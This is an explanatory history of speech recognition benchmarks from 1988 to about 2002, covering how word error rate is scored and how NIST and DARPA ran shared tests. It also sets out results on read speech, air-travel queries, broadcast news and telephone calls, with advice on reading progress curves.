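# Speech recognition error rates from 1988 to 2012, and how to judge the pace of progress from benchmark curves

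## How speech recognisers were tested and scored

Automatic speech recognition is the conversion of recorded speech into written words by a computer. Much of the evidence for how fast it improved before 2010 comes from a single chart, on which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plotted test results from 1988 to 2009. The horizontal axis shows the year, and the vertical axis shows the word error rate, which is roughly the number of mistakes per hundred words spoken. The vertical axis is logarithmic, marked at 1%, 10% and 100%, so equal vertical distances represent equal ratios between error rates.

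Each line on the chart shows results for one benchmark, a fixed task with shared training data, test recordings and scoring rules that different laboratories use to compare their systems. A version on a NIST slide, whose axis stops at 2003, groups the lines by kind of speech (read aloud, spontaneous, broadcast, conversational), with smaller labels for vocabulary size, noise, varied microphones and foreign languages. A copy headed *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* adds the benchmarks' names, including Resource Management (read sentences with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words) and Switchboard (telephone calls). A version with more recent results is on the web page for NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation*, a test series that began in 2002.

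Each point on a best-result curve is the lowest error rate that any participant reported on a benchmark at a given date. For broadcast news, *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gave a lowest rate of 13.5%, against 16.2% the year before. IBM's system scored the 13.5%, but significance tests could not separate it from the entries of Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. Luck plays some part in who wins a near-tie like this. The curve also does not show processing time. The best system of 1998 took about 2,000 times as long to process a recording as the recording lasted, and the lowest rate among systems limited to less than ten times was 16.1%.

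### From sound to words

Until about 2011, most recognisers had the same main parts. The recogniser cut the recording into overlapping slices, typically starting a hundredth of a second apart, and reduced each slice to a short list of numbers describing how the sound's energy was spread over low and high frequencies. The acoustic model then scored how well the sound fitted each candidate speech unit, such as a single vowel or consonant. It used a hidden Markov model (HMM), which treats speech as a sequence of unseen states, each producing a short stretch of sound. A vowel might have three states, for its beginning, middle and end. Each state had a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), a set of overlapping bell curves fitted to many examples of that sound in the training recordings, and a slice that fell where the curves were high got a good score. A pronouncing dictionary combined the speech units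 into words.

Sound alone often doesn't determine which words were spoken. "A name" and "an aim", for example, are nearly the same string of speech units, and no acoustic model will reliably tell them apart. The language model, which scores how likely a sequence of words is, has to distinguish them using the neighbouring words. Its probabilities usually came from counting how often each word followed the one or two words before it in a large body of text.

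The third part is the search. The recogniser looks for the word sequence with the highest value of

P(sound | words) × P(words)

where the acoustic model supplies the first factor and the language model the second. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words there are 10²⁴ possible sentences of eight words, so no program can try them all. The search instead works through the recording from start to finish, extending many partial sentences at once and dropping those whose running score has fallen too far behind the best. Now and then it drops the right one.

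The early DARPA tests show roughly how much the language model contributed to accuracy. (DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, is the Pentagon's research agency and was called ARPA from 1993 to 1996.) *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures* (Pallett, 1988) set out rules for the Resource Management task that required each site to run its recogniser under two conditions. In one, any of the 991 words in the lexicon could follow any other. In the other, a "word-pair grammar" listed which words could follow which, reducing the perplexity to about 60. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely choices a language model leaves open for the next word. In the best results of October 1987, the recognisers got about 96% of the words right. Without a grammar, the figure could be as low as 20%.

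### Counting the errors

To score a recogniser, the testers compare its output with a reference transcript, which a person has made by listening to the recording. They count three kinds of error. A substitution (S) is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion (D) is a spoken word missing from the output, and an insertion (I) is an extra word that nobody said. With N for the number of words in the reference transcript, the word error rate (WER) is

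WER = (S + D + I) / N × 100%

The rate can exceed 100%, because N counts only the words actually spoken and a recogniser can insert any number of extra words. For the worst results without a grammar in 1987, Pallett quotes representative rates of 78% substitutions, 75% insertions and 1.5% deletions, which add up to a WER of 154.5%.

Before errors can be counted, the output must be aligned with the reference transcript by deciding which output word goes with which reference word. Matching words by position doesn't work, because one missing word shifts everything after it by one place. The manual for sclite, NIST's scoring program, gives the standard procedure. A correct match has a weight of 0, an insertion or a deletion 3, and a substitution 4, and the program finds the alignment with the lowest total. It uses dynamic programming, filling in a table with the lowest-total way of matching the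 first few reference words to the first few output words, then extending each entry one word at a time until it has covered both transcripts. Fisher and Fiscus explain the choice of weights in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*. One wrong word could also be treated as a deletion followed by an insertion, but since 4 is less than 3 + 3, the program records it as a single substitution. The weights are used only to find the alignment, and every error counts as one in the score.

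Take an invented sentence of ten words, "the captain did not send the second boat before noon", and suppose that the recogniser's output is "the captain did send a second boat out before noon". The cheapest alignment is this:

| Reference | the | captain | did | not | send | the | second | boat | – | before | noon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | the | captain | did | – | send | a | second | boat | out | before | noon |
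| Error | | | | D | | S | | | I | | |

There is one error of each kind, so the WER is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Eight of the ten reference words are correct, so the score would be 80% on a simpler measure that leaves out insertions.

The lost "not" reverses the meaning of the sentence, while the other two errors hardly matter. A second recogniser might output "captain did not send a second boat out before noon", which keeps "not" but loses the opening "the". It also has one deletion, one substitution and one insertion, so its WER is again 30%, though anybody reading this version would understand what happened. The sclite program can give words different weights, but the ordinary WER counts them all equally. After its 1998 tests, NIST compared several ways of scoring on a task of searching news recordings, and found that error rates based on names correlated best with search quality. Search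 quality also declined only gradually as the overall WER rose. A lower WER is therefore good evidence that one recogniser transcribes the same recordings more accurately than another, but much weaker evidence about how useful either of them is.

The reference transcript also depends on judgement, because two careful listeners may write down the same mumbled sound as "what are" and "what're". Researchers in the ARPA programme agreed on a format that lists both versions in the reference and gives the recogniser credit for either. When a word is so faint that it might not be there, such as a quick "the", the reference can include an empty alternative so that a recogniser isn't penalised for leaving the word out.

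A more technical weakness lies in the alignment. The program always picks the alignment with the lowest total error penalty, so it pairs up unrelated words and some errors go uncounted. Melvyn Hunt, a speech researcher, measured the effect by simulation, and Pallett reports his figures. For output about as good as the best of 1987, the effect was negligible, with an estimated insertion rate of 2.46% against a true rate of 2.54%. The effect was large for very bad output. With 19% of words correct, a true deletion rate of 26.9% was measured as 0.16%, and a true insertion rate of 100% as 73.2%. With substitutions included, the measured WER would have been about 154% and the true one about 181%. Hunt preferred the share of words correctly recognised, which the alignment hardly distorted, but that measure ignores insertions. The bias matters little for reading NIST's chart, since it is serious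 only where most of the output is wrong.

Fisher and Fiscus, who worked at NIST, tried aligning words by how similar they sound. In a blind comparison, thirteen speech experts each looked at 25 sentences aligned both ways and preferred the sound-based version in 292 of 325 choices. Sound-based alignment gave a better diagnosis of which words a recogniser had confused, but the fixed weights of 3, 3 and 4 remained the default in sclite.

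### The shared tests

A score of this kind means little if every laboratory picks its own recordings and does its own counting. That was nearly the case at the first DARPA benchmark test, in March 1987. Two sites, the Massachusetts research company BBN and Carnegie Mellon University (CMU), reported results, each on a different set of 100 sentences, and there was no agreed scoring software. Their systems also wrote words differently. CMU's could output "CITRUS-1", where the number marked one of several pronunciations, and BBN's treated San Diego as two words where the official word list had one. Both differences could be counted as errors when the recogniser had made none.

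The National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, combined the best features of the sites' own scoring programs into a common one and distributed it for the tests of October 1987. The Bureau took longer to work out how to choose the recordings. For October it reused ten sentences from each of four speakers because BBN's system had made mistakes on them in March, and it wanted to show progress on hard cases. Pallett concedes that this biased the scores downward and that nobody did the analysis of progress.

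The tests of June 1988 look much more like the later ones. The Bureau picked 25 unused sentences from each of twelve speakers, 300 in all, and gave the same set to systems trained on one speaker's voice and to systems meant for any voice. It held back other recordings for future years. A month before the tests, researchers from several DARPA sites had noticed that eight of the twelve test speakers also appeared in the recordings collected for developing the any-voice systems. They agreed on a standard training set of 72 speakers that excluded all the test speakers, since a recogniser might otherwise score well because it had been fitted to their voices. The sampling was still imperfect, because the Bureau took the sentences in blocks from the recording sessions instead of at random, and speakers tend to read carefully at the start of a session and more casually towards the end.

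From then on the division of labour was fairly stable. DARPA set the task and paid for much of the research. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* (Hogan, Carnahan and colleagues, 2001) describes how NIST worked with DARPA to prepare one set of recordings for development and another for evaluation; the developers ran their own systems on them and returned the results. The same software scored every site's output, and the participants then met at a workshop to compare error rates and methods. The rules were written down beforehand. For example, NIST's *The 2009 (RT-09) Rich Transcription Meeting Recognition Evaluation Plan* (2009) takes seventeen pages to specify the tasks, performance measures and test recordings for a single round.

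### Why the agency wanted scores

Part of the reason a research field had so much machinery for testing goes back to 1969, when John Pierce, a senior and respected engineer at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. Its abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), says that the subject has glamour and money but that "results have been less glamorous".

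Pierce argued that people understand speech largely by guessing from what they already know, and predicted that a machine for general use would therefore need something like a native speaker's intelligence and command of the language. In *Whither Speech Recognition*, a short article that borrows Pierce's title, Furui (2015) retells his example of a noisy train on which native speakers of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce also complained that researchers spent a great deal of time and money building elaborate systems without doing experiments, and gained no clear and certain knowledge. According to Furui, the letter led Bell Labs to stop its speech recognition research, which resumed some years later under a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT.

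Mark Liberman, the linguist who founded the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes many of the shared recordings, has said in a series of talks that US funding for research on speech recognition and machine translation dried up from 1975 to 1986. He attributes this to Pierce's letter and a critical 1966 report on machine translation from a committee Pierce chaired. The dates fit only loosely, because DARPA ran a large programme on speech understanding in the first half of the 1970s, after the letter had appeared. DARPA's frustration with that programme probably mattered at least as much.

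Liberman's account of how the funding returned is more convincing. Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, restarted it in the mid-1980s on condition that a neutral body would test everyone on the same data with the same measure. This answered Pierce's second complaint but not his first. Sponsors who could not judge the science could still see whether the error rate had fallen since the previous year, and laboratories could not get by on impressive demonstrations alone. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, even say that no other sort of programme could have found funding at the time, at least in America.

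The testing was unpopular at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce thought the project was hopeless and doubted that measuring it would help. Liberman recalls that some speech researchers felt they were back in first grade, told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. But researchers could also use the scoring software and development recordings between official rounds, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour.

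## Error rates on limited-vocabulary and read speech, 1988 to 1995

Between 1988 and 1995 the DARPA tests used three main kinds of material: short read-aloud sentences about naval matters, spoken requests for flight information, and newspaper text read aloud. Laboratories could enter most tests under several conditions, so a single year often has half a dozen lowest error rates.

The organisers varied the language model, the vocabulary size, the microphone, and whether the recogniser had trained on the test speaker's voice (speaker-dependent) or not (speaker-independent). A trigram language model usually gives fewer errors than a bigram model because it uses the two preceding words rather than one.

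### Resource Management

For the Resource Management task, BBN wrote 2,800 sentences of the kind a naval officer might put to a database, and Texas Instruments recorded people reading them. The task was narrow, which made recognition easier. As Pallett explains, the official list of 991 words covered everything in the recordings, so recognisers didn't have to handle words outside their vocabulary. BBN also developed the word-pair grammar from the Resource Management material itself.

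Pallett's representative figures for the best results of October 1987 are 2.5% substitutions, 2.5% insertions and 1.5% deletions, which add up to a WER of 6.5%. This is only a rough starting point, because the test included sentences chosen for their difficulty and Pallett doesn't say whether the figures come from speaker-dependent or speaker-independent systems.

The February 1991 results are much firmer. Pallett's report on that month's tests, *Session 2*, lists the scores on 300 sentences for each type of system. With the word-pair grammar, CMU had the lowest speaker-independent error rate, 3.6%, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had the lowest speaker-dependent rate, 1.8%. Lincoln's speaker-independent system scored 4.4%, so training on the speaker's voice seems to have removed more than half of the errors. Without a grammar, the lowest rates were 17.0% for speaker-independent systems and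 8.7% for speaker-dependent ones.

BBN entered two speaker-independent systems, one trained on 109 speakers and the other on only 12. Both scored 3.8%, and NIST's significance test on whole sentences found no significant difference between either system and CMU's winning one. If the sentences averaged about eight words, as Hunt assumed in his simulation, the gap between 3.6% and 3.8% is about five words in the whole test.

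The researchers at the workshop disagreed about whether the task was still useful. Hy Murveit of SRI International, a Californian research institute, thought that further progress on unfamiliar speakers depended on how much information anyone could extract from the 3,990 training sentences. Richard Schwartz of BBN objected that the error rate was still falling steadily.

A year later the organisers had a new corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text ready. Pallett, in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (CSR stands for continuous speech recognition), writes that it was "intended to supplant" Resource Management and to supplement the flight task. The planners wanted general-purpose English with a large vocabulary and a high perplexity. Their stated reason was that the old task was too narrow, and Pallett doesn't claim that recognisers had reached their limit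 on it. NIST's official tests of November 1992 used only the newspaper and flight material, so the rates of 3.6% and 1.8% were the last that Resource Management produced as the main test of read speech.

### Air travel queries

In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) task, people worked through invented travel problems by asking a computer in their own words for flights, fares and connections. For the early recordings at Texas Instruments, a hidden person did some of the computer's work. The recognisers typically had vocabularies of fewer than 2,000 words. DARPA was mainly interested in whether a system retrieved the right answer from an airline database, and NIST first scored transcription separately in February 1991.

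Error rates were far higher than on Resource Management. The lowest was 15.7%, on 145 queries that made sense without their context. It came from a joint entry in which BBN's recogniser produced a ranked list of candidate sentences and software from the computer company Unisys chose the first that fitted its rules of grammar and meaning. BBN's recogniser alone scored 16.1%.

The number of words to choose from at each point can't explain the gap, because ATIS looked easier by that measure. Doug Paul of Lincoln Laboratory put the perplexity of ATIS queries at 22, against about 60 for Resource Management. The figures are only roughly comparable because they come from different kinds of language model, but they make it likely that most of the extra difficulty came from the way people spoke and the shortage of training recordings. One of the nine test speakers said "uh" 24 times in twelve sentences,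 and about half of that speaker's words were misrecognised. Murveit guessed that the error rate would be close to 15% without the two worst speakers, and perhaps 10% if recognisers could handle the "ums" and "ers". Patti Price, another participant, said that ATIS was evidently harder "but we don't know why".

John Makhoul of BBN complained that nobody could compare the systems properly because each laboratory used its own training recordings and language model. BBN's own results supported him, since its recogniser had an error rate of 22.8% with an agreed set of training recordings and a bigram model, but 16.1% with extra recordings and a stronger language model. SRI was reluctant to commit to a fixed baseline because it thought one chosen with so little training data would be the wrong one. Francis Kubala of BBN replied that a poor baseline could still show which changes helped, and that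 the organisers could change it later.

Error rates then fell quickly. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues report in *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* that in November 1992 BBN had the lowest rate, 4.3%, on 674 queries that the database could answer. On the queries that needed no context, the closest match to the February 1991 test, BBN's rate was 4.0%. That is about a quarter of the lowest rate in February 1991, though the speakers were new and laboratories had much more training material by then. BBN's rate was 14.5% on the unanswerable queries and 7.6% on all queries combined.

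In the December 1993 tests, the lowest error rate on answerable queries was 3.3%, again from BBN, though the difference between BBN and CMU was not significant. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, warn that a single recording could shift the scores on the full set of queries. One utterance, in which a microphone left open picked up the experimenter's quiet remarks, added about 0.3 percentage points to most laboratories' WER on that set. The source of the queries mattered even more. In 1992, BBN's recogniser had an error rate of 8.4% on queries collected at AT&T and 1.3% on those collected at SRI. The 1993 test contained no AT&T queries. NIST's own recordings took their place and were the hardest that year.

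By 1993 transcription was no longer the main obstacle to answering ATIS queries. CMU's system gave a wrong answer or none to 13.2% of the answerable queries from speech, and to 9.3% from a correct transcript, so perfect recognition would have removed less than a third of its failures. The newspaper corpus had replaced Resource Management, but it did not replace ATIS because the planners had always meant to run ATIS alongside it. NIST's papers on the 1992 and 1993 tests give no date for ending ATIS.

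### Newspaper text

The first newspaper test, in February 1992, was a trial run. Texas Instruments, SRI and MIT had recorded more than 80 hours of speech, mostly sentences read from the *Wall Street Journal*. The organisers set aside about 7,200 sentences by 84 speakers to train speaker-independent systems, and prepared tests with vocabularies of 5,000 and 20,000 words. Unlike the Resource Management tests, these included some words outside the vocabulary, about 2% in the speaker-independent sets.

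Four laboratories took part, and they had a month to report their results after receiving the test recordings. When the speakers read the punctuation aloud, saying "comma" and "period", the lowest speaker-independent error rates were 16.6% with the 5,000-word vocabulary and 32.8% with the 20,000-word one. When they left the punctuation out, the lowest rates were 17.1% and 37.9%. Pallett gave only the best scores, without naming the laboratories that achieved them, and warned against treating them as the state of the art. One team had moved its recogniser from the flight task in three working weeks.

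Error rates on the official November 1992 test were much lower. Every participant now had to run a baseline test with the 5,000-word vocabulary and a common bigram model, the kind of fixed condition BBN had argued for. On 310 sentences from twelve speakers, CMU had an error rate of 6.9%, significantly lower than the rate of each of the five other laboratories. With a trigram model, its rate was 5.3%. CMU also had the lowest 20,000-word rates, 15.2% with the bigram and 12.8% with the trigram.

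In November 1993 the organisers changed the format again. Each laboratory had to enter at least one of two main tests, called hubs, and could also enter any of several optional tests, called spokes. Both hubs used clean recordings of ten speakers reading twenty sentences each. The larger hub drew its sentences from a 64,000-word vocabulary, but its compulsory condition used a standard trigram model with only 20,000 words, so any word outside that list was a certain error. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supplied language models based on *Journal* text from 1987 to 1989. For the acoustic models, each laboratory chose between two standard training sets of about 30,000 sentences, roughly four times as much data as in 1992.

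LIMSI had the lowest error rate in this condition, 11.7%, but the difference between it and Cambridge's HTK system (named after its software, the HMM Toolkit) was not statistically significant. Neither LIMSI nor Cambridge was an ARPA contractor. The same LIMSI recogniser scored 15.2% with a bigram model instead of the trigram. BBN also entered an optional condition that allowed any training data and language model, and reduced its error rate by a relative 13.9%, from 14.2% to about 12.2%.

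The organisers added the smaller hub, with a 5,000-word vocabulary, because some laboratories found that full 20,000-word systems took too long to run. Cambridge had the lowest rate with the standard bigram, 8.7%, higher than CMU's 6.9% under nearly the same rules a year earlier. It also had the lowest rate in the unrestricted condition, 4.9%, slightly below CMU's 5.3%. The recognisers probably hadn't got worse, since the speakers were new and only five laboratories entered this hub.

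The choice of speakers could considerably affect the results of such a small test. In the larger hub, three of the ten speakers talked at 165 to 175 words a minute and had unusually high error rates on every kind of system, while the other seven spoke at about 115 to 145. Pallett and colleagues report a general view that larger test sets would have been more informative. Laboratories also challenged 151 reference transcripts across the 1993 newspaper tests, and NIST revised 83, mostly to allow a second spelling or to settle an ambiguous word.

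### The lowest rates side by side

The table gives the lowest WER for the main conditions from February 1991 to December 1993. "Headset" means the close-talking microphone that was standard in these tests. The *Wall Street Journal* entries are for text read without spoken punctuation unless otherwise noted.

| Benchmark | Test date | Lowest WER | System | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Management | Feb 1991 | 3.6% | CMU | Speaker-independent, word-pair grammar |
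| Resource Management | Feb 1991 | 17.0% | CMU | Speaker-independent, no grammar |
| Resource Management | Feb 1991 | 1.8% | MIT Lincoln | Speaker-dependent, word-pair grammar |
| Resource Management | Feb 1991 | 8.7% | MIT Lincoln | Speaker-dependent, no grammar |
| ATIS | Feb 1991 | 15.7% | Unisys with BBN | Queries needing no context |
| ATIS | Nov 1992 | 4.3% | BBN | All answerable queries |
| ATIS | Dec 1993 | 3.3% | BBN | All answerable queries |
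| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Feb 1992 | 17.1% | Not named | Speaker-independent, headset, rehearsal |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Nov 1992 | 6.9% | CMU | Speaker-independent, headset, standard bigram |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Nov 1992 | 5.3% | CMU | Speaker-independent, headset, trigram |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Nov 1993 | 8.7% | Cambridge HTK | Speaker-independent, headset, standard bigram |
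| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Nov 1993 | 4.9% | Cambridge HTK | Speaker-independent, headset, any training or language model |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 20,000 words | Feb 1992 | 37.9% | Not named | Speaker-independent, headset, rehearsal |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 20,000 words | Nov 1992 | 15.2% | CMU | Speaker-independent, headset, standard bigram |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 20,000 words | Nov 1992 | 12.8% | CMU | Speaker-independent, headset, trigram |
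| *Wall Street Journal*, 64,000 words | Nov 1993 | 11.7% | LIMSI | Speaker-independent, headset, standard 20,000-word trigram |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Feb 1992 | 10.6% | Not named | Speaker-dependent, 2,400 training sentences per speaker, rehearsal |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Nov 1992 | 5.6% | MIT Lincoln | Speaker-dependent, same three-speaker design, trigram |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 5,000 words | Nov 1992 | 17.7% | CMU | Speaker-independent, other microphones |
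| *Wall Street Journal*, dictation | Nov 1992 | 24.9% | BBN | Speaker-independent, spontaneous, trigram |
| *Wall Street Journal*, dictation | Nov 1993 | 19.1% | BBN | Speaker-independent, spontaneous |

Mixing these conditions can produce a false trend. The lowest 5,000-word error rate of any kind in February 1992 was 6.7%, from a speaker-dependent system that had trained on about 2,400 sentences from each test speaker. The speakers also read the punctuation aloud, which usually made the task easier. In November, CMU's baseline rate with the same vocabulary was 6.9%, for unfamiliar speakers reading without spoken punctuation. Plotting the two rates as one line would wrongly imply that recognition of newspaper text had not improved in nine months. Under the November conditions, the rate fell from 17.1% to 6.9% over that period, though part of the fall reflects how hurried the February rehearsal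 was.

Pallett himself made a slip of this kind in his account of the rehearsal. In one comparison he gives 14.7% for systems trained on 600 sentences per speaker, but his table and his next comparison both give 12.9%. The 14.7% figure is from the 20,000-word test of systems with four times as much training material.

### Unfamiliar microphones and an unlimited vocabulary

Nearly all of the lowest error rates on newspaper text were measured on speech read into a good headset in a quiet room. The organisers had also recorded with other microphones from the start, but Pallett and colleagues write that some developers "consistently declined" to report results on material that DARPA's managers particularly wanted to see, such as recordings from a second microphone. In December 1992 DARPA therefore had NIST run a "stress test", in which the laboratories had to freeze their systems and then process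 320 recordings without being told what they were. Reactions were mixed, and the groups of recordings were too small for many of the significance tests to be conclusive.

Changing the microphone could raise the error rate sharply. In November 1992 one version of CMU's recogniser had an error rate of 8.1% with the headset and 38.5% with other microphones. CMU then added a step that adjusts the sound for the microphone, which lowered the error rate with other microphones to 17.7% but raised the headset rate to 9.4%. A curve drawn from headset results alone would show an improvement of this kind as an increase in errors.

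The spokes of 1993 covered more of these conditions, though each had only one to three participants. On recordings from a telephone handset, SRI's recogniser had a WER of 19.1%, BBN's 29.3% and that of Dragon Systems, a dictation company, 65.4%. Adapting to the handset beforehand reduced BBN's rate to 12.5%. BBN also tested ten speakers who were hard to recognise, such as non-native speakers of American English. Its WER fell from 32.0% to 14.5% after the system adapted to forty sentences from each speaker. In another spoke, journalists made up news-style sentences as they dictated. The BBN recogniser that scored 14.2% on the larger hub scored 24.7% on these, and a version modified for dictation scored 19.1%.

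Meanwhile the vocabulary of the main test kept growing. *The 1994 HTK Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition System* (Woodland, Leggetter and colleagues, 1995) describes a recogniser with up to 65,000 words that Cambridge had by November 1994. Its language model predicted each word from the previous three, and the system adapted to each speaker's voice as it went along, without a correct transcript. It had the lowest error rate on the main hub test, both when systems had to use the standard training data and language model and when there were no restrictions.

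In November 1995 the organisers finally built a central test around the microphones. The text now came from several North American business publications as well as the *Journal*, and the vocabulary was unlimited. Fiscus, Garofolo and Pallett (1996), in *CSR-IV HUB3*, describe recordings of forty people, each reading a fifteen-sentence article into eight microphones at once. Gauvain, Lamel and colleagues (1996), in *Developments in continuous speech dictation using the 1995 ARPA NAB news task*, say the test was meant to improve recognition of read speech with background noise and unknown microphones. LIMSI's recogniser had a WER of 9.1% with the headset and 17.5% with the other microphones. The readers and the text were the same, so nearly all of that difference must come from the microphones and the noise they picked up.

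## Error rates on broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings, 1993 to 2009

While tests of read speech continued, researchers also began testing recognisers on recordings they had much less control over: radio and television news, telephone conversations and, from 2002, meetings. Progress on these was uneven. In 2007 the best recogniser still made about 41 errors per 100 words on conference-room meetings recorded only with table-top microphones.

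### Broadcast news

DARPA sponsored the broadcast tests, which began in 1995 with a pilot on *Marketplace*, an American radio programme about business. The lowest error rate in the pilot was about 27%. According to NIST's *Benchmark Tests* (2007), an index of its evaluations, the full series ran from 1996 to 1999.

A news programme may go from a presenter reading a script in a studio to a reporter in a noisy street, and then to a witness on a poor telephone line. The planners wanted this variety because, as *The 1997 Hub-4E Evaluation Plan* explains, they expected a mixture of read and spontaneous speech, and of studio and field recordings, to push laboratories towards recognisers that adapt better. NIST's *1999 Broadcast News Recognition Evaluation* (2007) also lists non-native speakers and background music as difficulties. A signature tune under the headlines makes recognition harder because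 it puts energy at the same frequencies as the vowels, which the acoustic model has mostly learned from speech without music.

A broadcast is also one long recording instead of a set of separate sentences. *Broadcast News Transcription Using HTK* (Woodland, Gales and colleagues, 1997) describes how Cambridge extended its read-speech recogniser for the 1996 test. The new system used a rough first transcription to help cut the recording into segments, grouped segments that sounded alike, and adapted its acoustic models to the test recordings. Its language model also kept a cache, which makes a word more probable once it has come up. That suits news, where a name usually recurs within a minute or two.

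LIMSI also started from read speech. According to *Recognizing Broadcast News*, it trained its acoustic models on the *Wall Street Journal* recordings, adjusted them with broadcast material, and had an error rate of 27.1% in November 1996. In that version of the test, people had already divided the programmes into segments. From 1997 the recognisers had to divide the programmes themselves.

Even so, the lowest rate in 1997 was 16.2%, about 40% below LIMSI's figure. Some of the fall probably came from easier recordings, since Cambridge's 1997 recogniser made noticeably more errors on development material from 1996 than on the 1997 test. The lowest rate fell to 13.5% in 1998. Pallett and colleagues used two sets of recordings for that year's test, each about an hour and a half long. One set came from the same period as the 1997 recordings and the other from a later period.

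Cambridge came close behind IBM in 1998, with an error rate of 13.8%. Woodland, Hain and colleagues had doubled the amount of acoustic training data, added broadcast transcripts to the language model's training text, and corrected for differences in the length of speakers' vocal tracts. These and other changes lowered Cambridge's error rate on the 1997 recordings by 13%. The best-result curve fell by 17% from 1997 to 1998, so Cambridge's improvement on a fixed set of recordings matches most of that fall.

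The Rich Transcription tests then replaced the broadcast series. Fiscus, Ajot and Garofolo, in *The Rich Transcription 2007 Meeting Recognition Evaluation*, explain that NIST set up the series for EARS (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), a DARPA programme. The programme's goal was transcripts that people could read easily, so "rich" transcripts also had to show who spoke, where sentences ended and where speakers had stumbled. NIST tested English broadcast news in April 2002, spring 2003 and October 2004, by which time it was also testing Mandarin and Arabic news.

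NIST's chart has separate lines for English news results with unlimited processing time, with ten times the length of the recording, and with no more than its length. These later results can be compared only when the time limit is the same.

By 2002 the organisers were looking for something harder. Fiscus and colleagues say that error rates on broadcast news had fallen to nearly six times the human rate. They argue that as recognisers approach human accuracy, ambiguities in the reference transcript make up a growing share of the measured errors, and that bigger test sets and more careful transcripts, which would fix this, are expensive. This is a good reason to worry about the cost of testing, but an odd reason to leave broadcast news. A recogniser that makes nearly six times as many errors as a person still has plenty of room to improve, and EARS kept testing broadcasts for another two years.

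### Telephone conversations

Switchboard is a collection of more than 2,900 telephone calls among about 550 Americans. The two people on each call were strangers, and the organisers gave them a topic to discuss. *Automatic Transcription of Conversational Telephone Speech* (Hain, Woodland and colleagues, 2003) explains that Switchboard's designers mainly wanted material for identifying speakers by their voices. The collection nevertheless became the main source of training data for transcribing calls in English.

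The CallHome collection has 200 calls between relatives or close friends, who could talk about whatever they liked. People who know each other well can use nicknames, half-finished sentences and allusions to shared events, where strangers with a set topic would have to name the things they mean. This probably makes their words harder for a language model to predict. Some calls also had a second or third person on the same end of the line.

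Both kinds of call are much harder to transcribe than a newspaper sentence. Suppose a caller says "I was, uh, I was prolly gonna call her". The pronouncing dictionary lists "probably" with three syllables, but the caller says it with two, and runs "going to" together into one word. If the language model was trained on newspapers, its training text probably never included "I was I was", and large amounts of transcribed conversation didn't exist to train it on instead. A recogniser may then replace the slurred word with a similar-sounding one, and that error makes the words around it harder to recognise.

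The telephone line also removes part of the sound. The recordings hold 8,000 measurements per second, so they cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 hertz. Cambridge used only the range from 125 to 3,800 hertz because the rest was often mostly noise. Much of the difference between an "s" and an "f" lies above that range. People also found the calls difficult to transcribe. Many laboratories corrected the original Switchboard transcripts for their own use, and Mississippi State University eventually transcribed the collection again.

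The first published error rate on Switchboard, from around 1993, was about 78%. This is a poor starting point for a curve because, as Hain and colleagues point out, the researchers were mainly interested in identifying topics and speakers, and they trained their recogniser on only a small part of the collection. Some of the steep fall that followed must therefore have come from laboratories starting to work seriously on transcription.

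NIST dates its regular series of telephone tests from 1997 to 2001, and the tests of those years drew on the 80 CallHome conversations that the Linguistic Data Consortium had not released for training. In March 2000 the test combined Switchboard and CallHome calls, with almost 43,000 words in the reference transcripts. NIST (2000) gives these results for the main systems:

| System | Substitutions | Deletions | Insertions | WER |
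|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge HTK | 15.2% | 7.7% | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| AT&T | 18.3% | 8.2% | 2.5% | 29.0% |
| BBN | 17.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 29.1% |
| Dragon, 1998 system | 19.2% | 7.3% | 3.6% | 30.0% |
| SRI | 19.5% | 6.9% | 3.7% | 30.2% |
| Mississippi State | 32.7% | 12.5% | 4.0% | 49.1% |
| NIST's vote over systems | 14.7% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 25.1% |

Dragon's entry is the most informative for judging progress, because in 2000 the company ran the system it had used in 1998. Of the new systems, only Cambridge's was clearly better than Dragon's. AT&T's and BBN's were better by about one percentage point, and SRI's was slightly worse. The table shows corrected results for AT&T and BBN, which had found faults in their original runs.

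The result in the last line comes from combining several systems' outputs by voting on each word. Voting lowered the error rate by only 0.3 percentage points compared with Cambridge alone, presumably because the other systems were much weaker. A best-result curve may include or exclude such votes, depending on how it is defined, but it should treat every year the same way.

In 2002 the lowest rate was 23.9%, again from Cambridge, and the lead over the other entrants was statistically significant. The test no longer included CallHome calls. Its six and a half hours of recordings came from the original Switchboard collection (now called Switchboard-1), a second collection called Switchboard-2, and calls from mobile phones. Researchers had gathered Switchboard-2 in stages in different regions of the United States, and the mobile calls were one of those stages.

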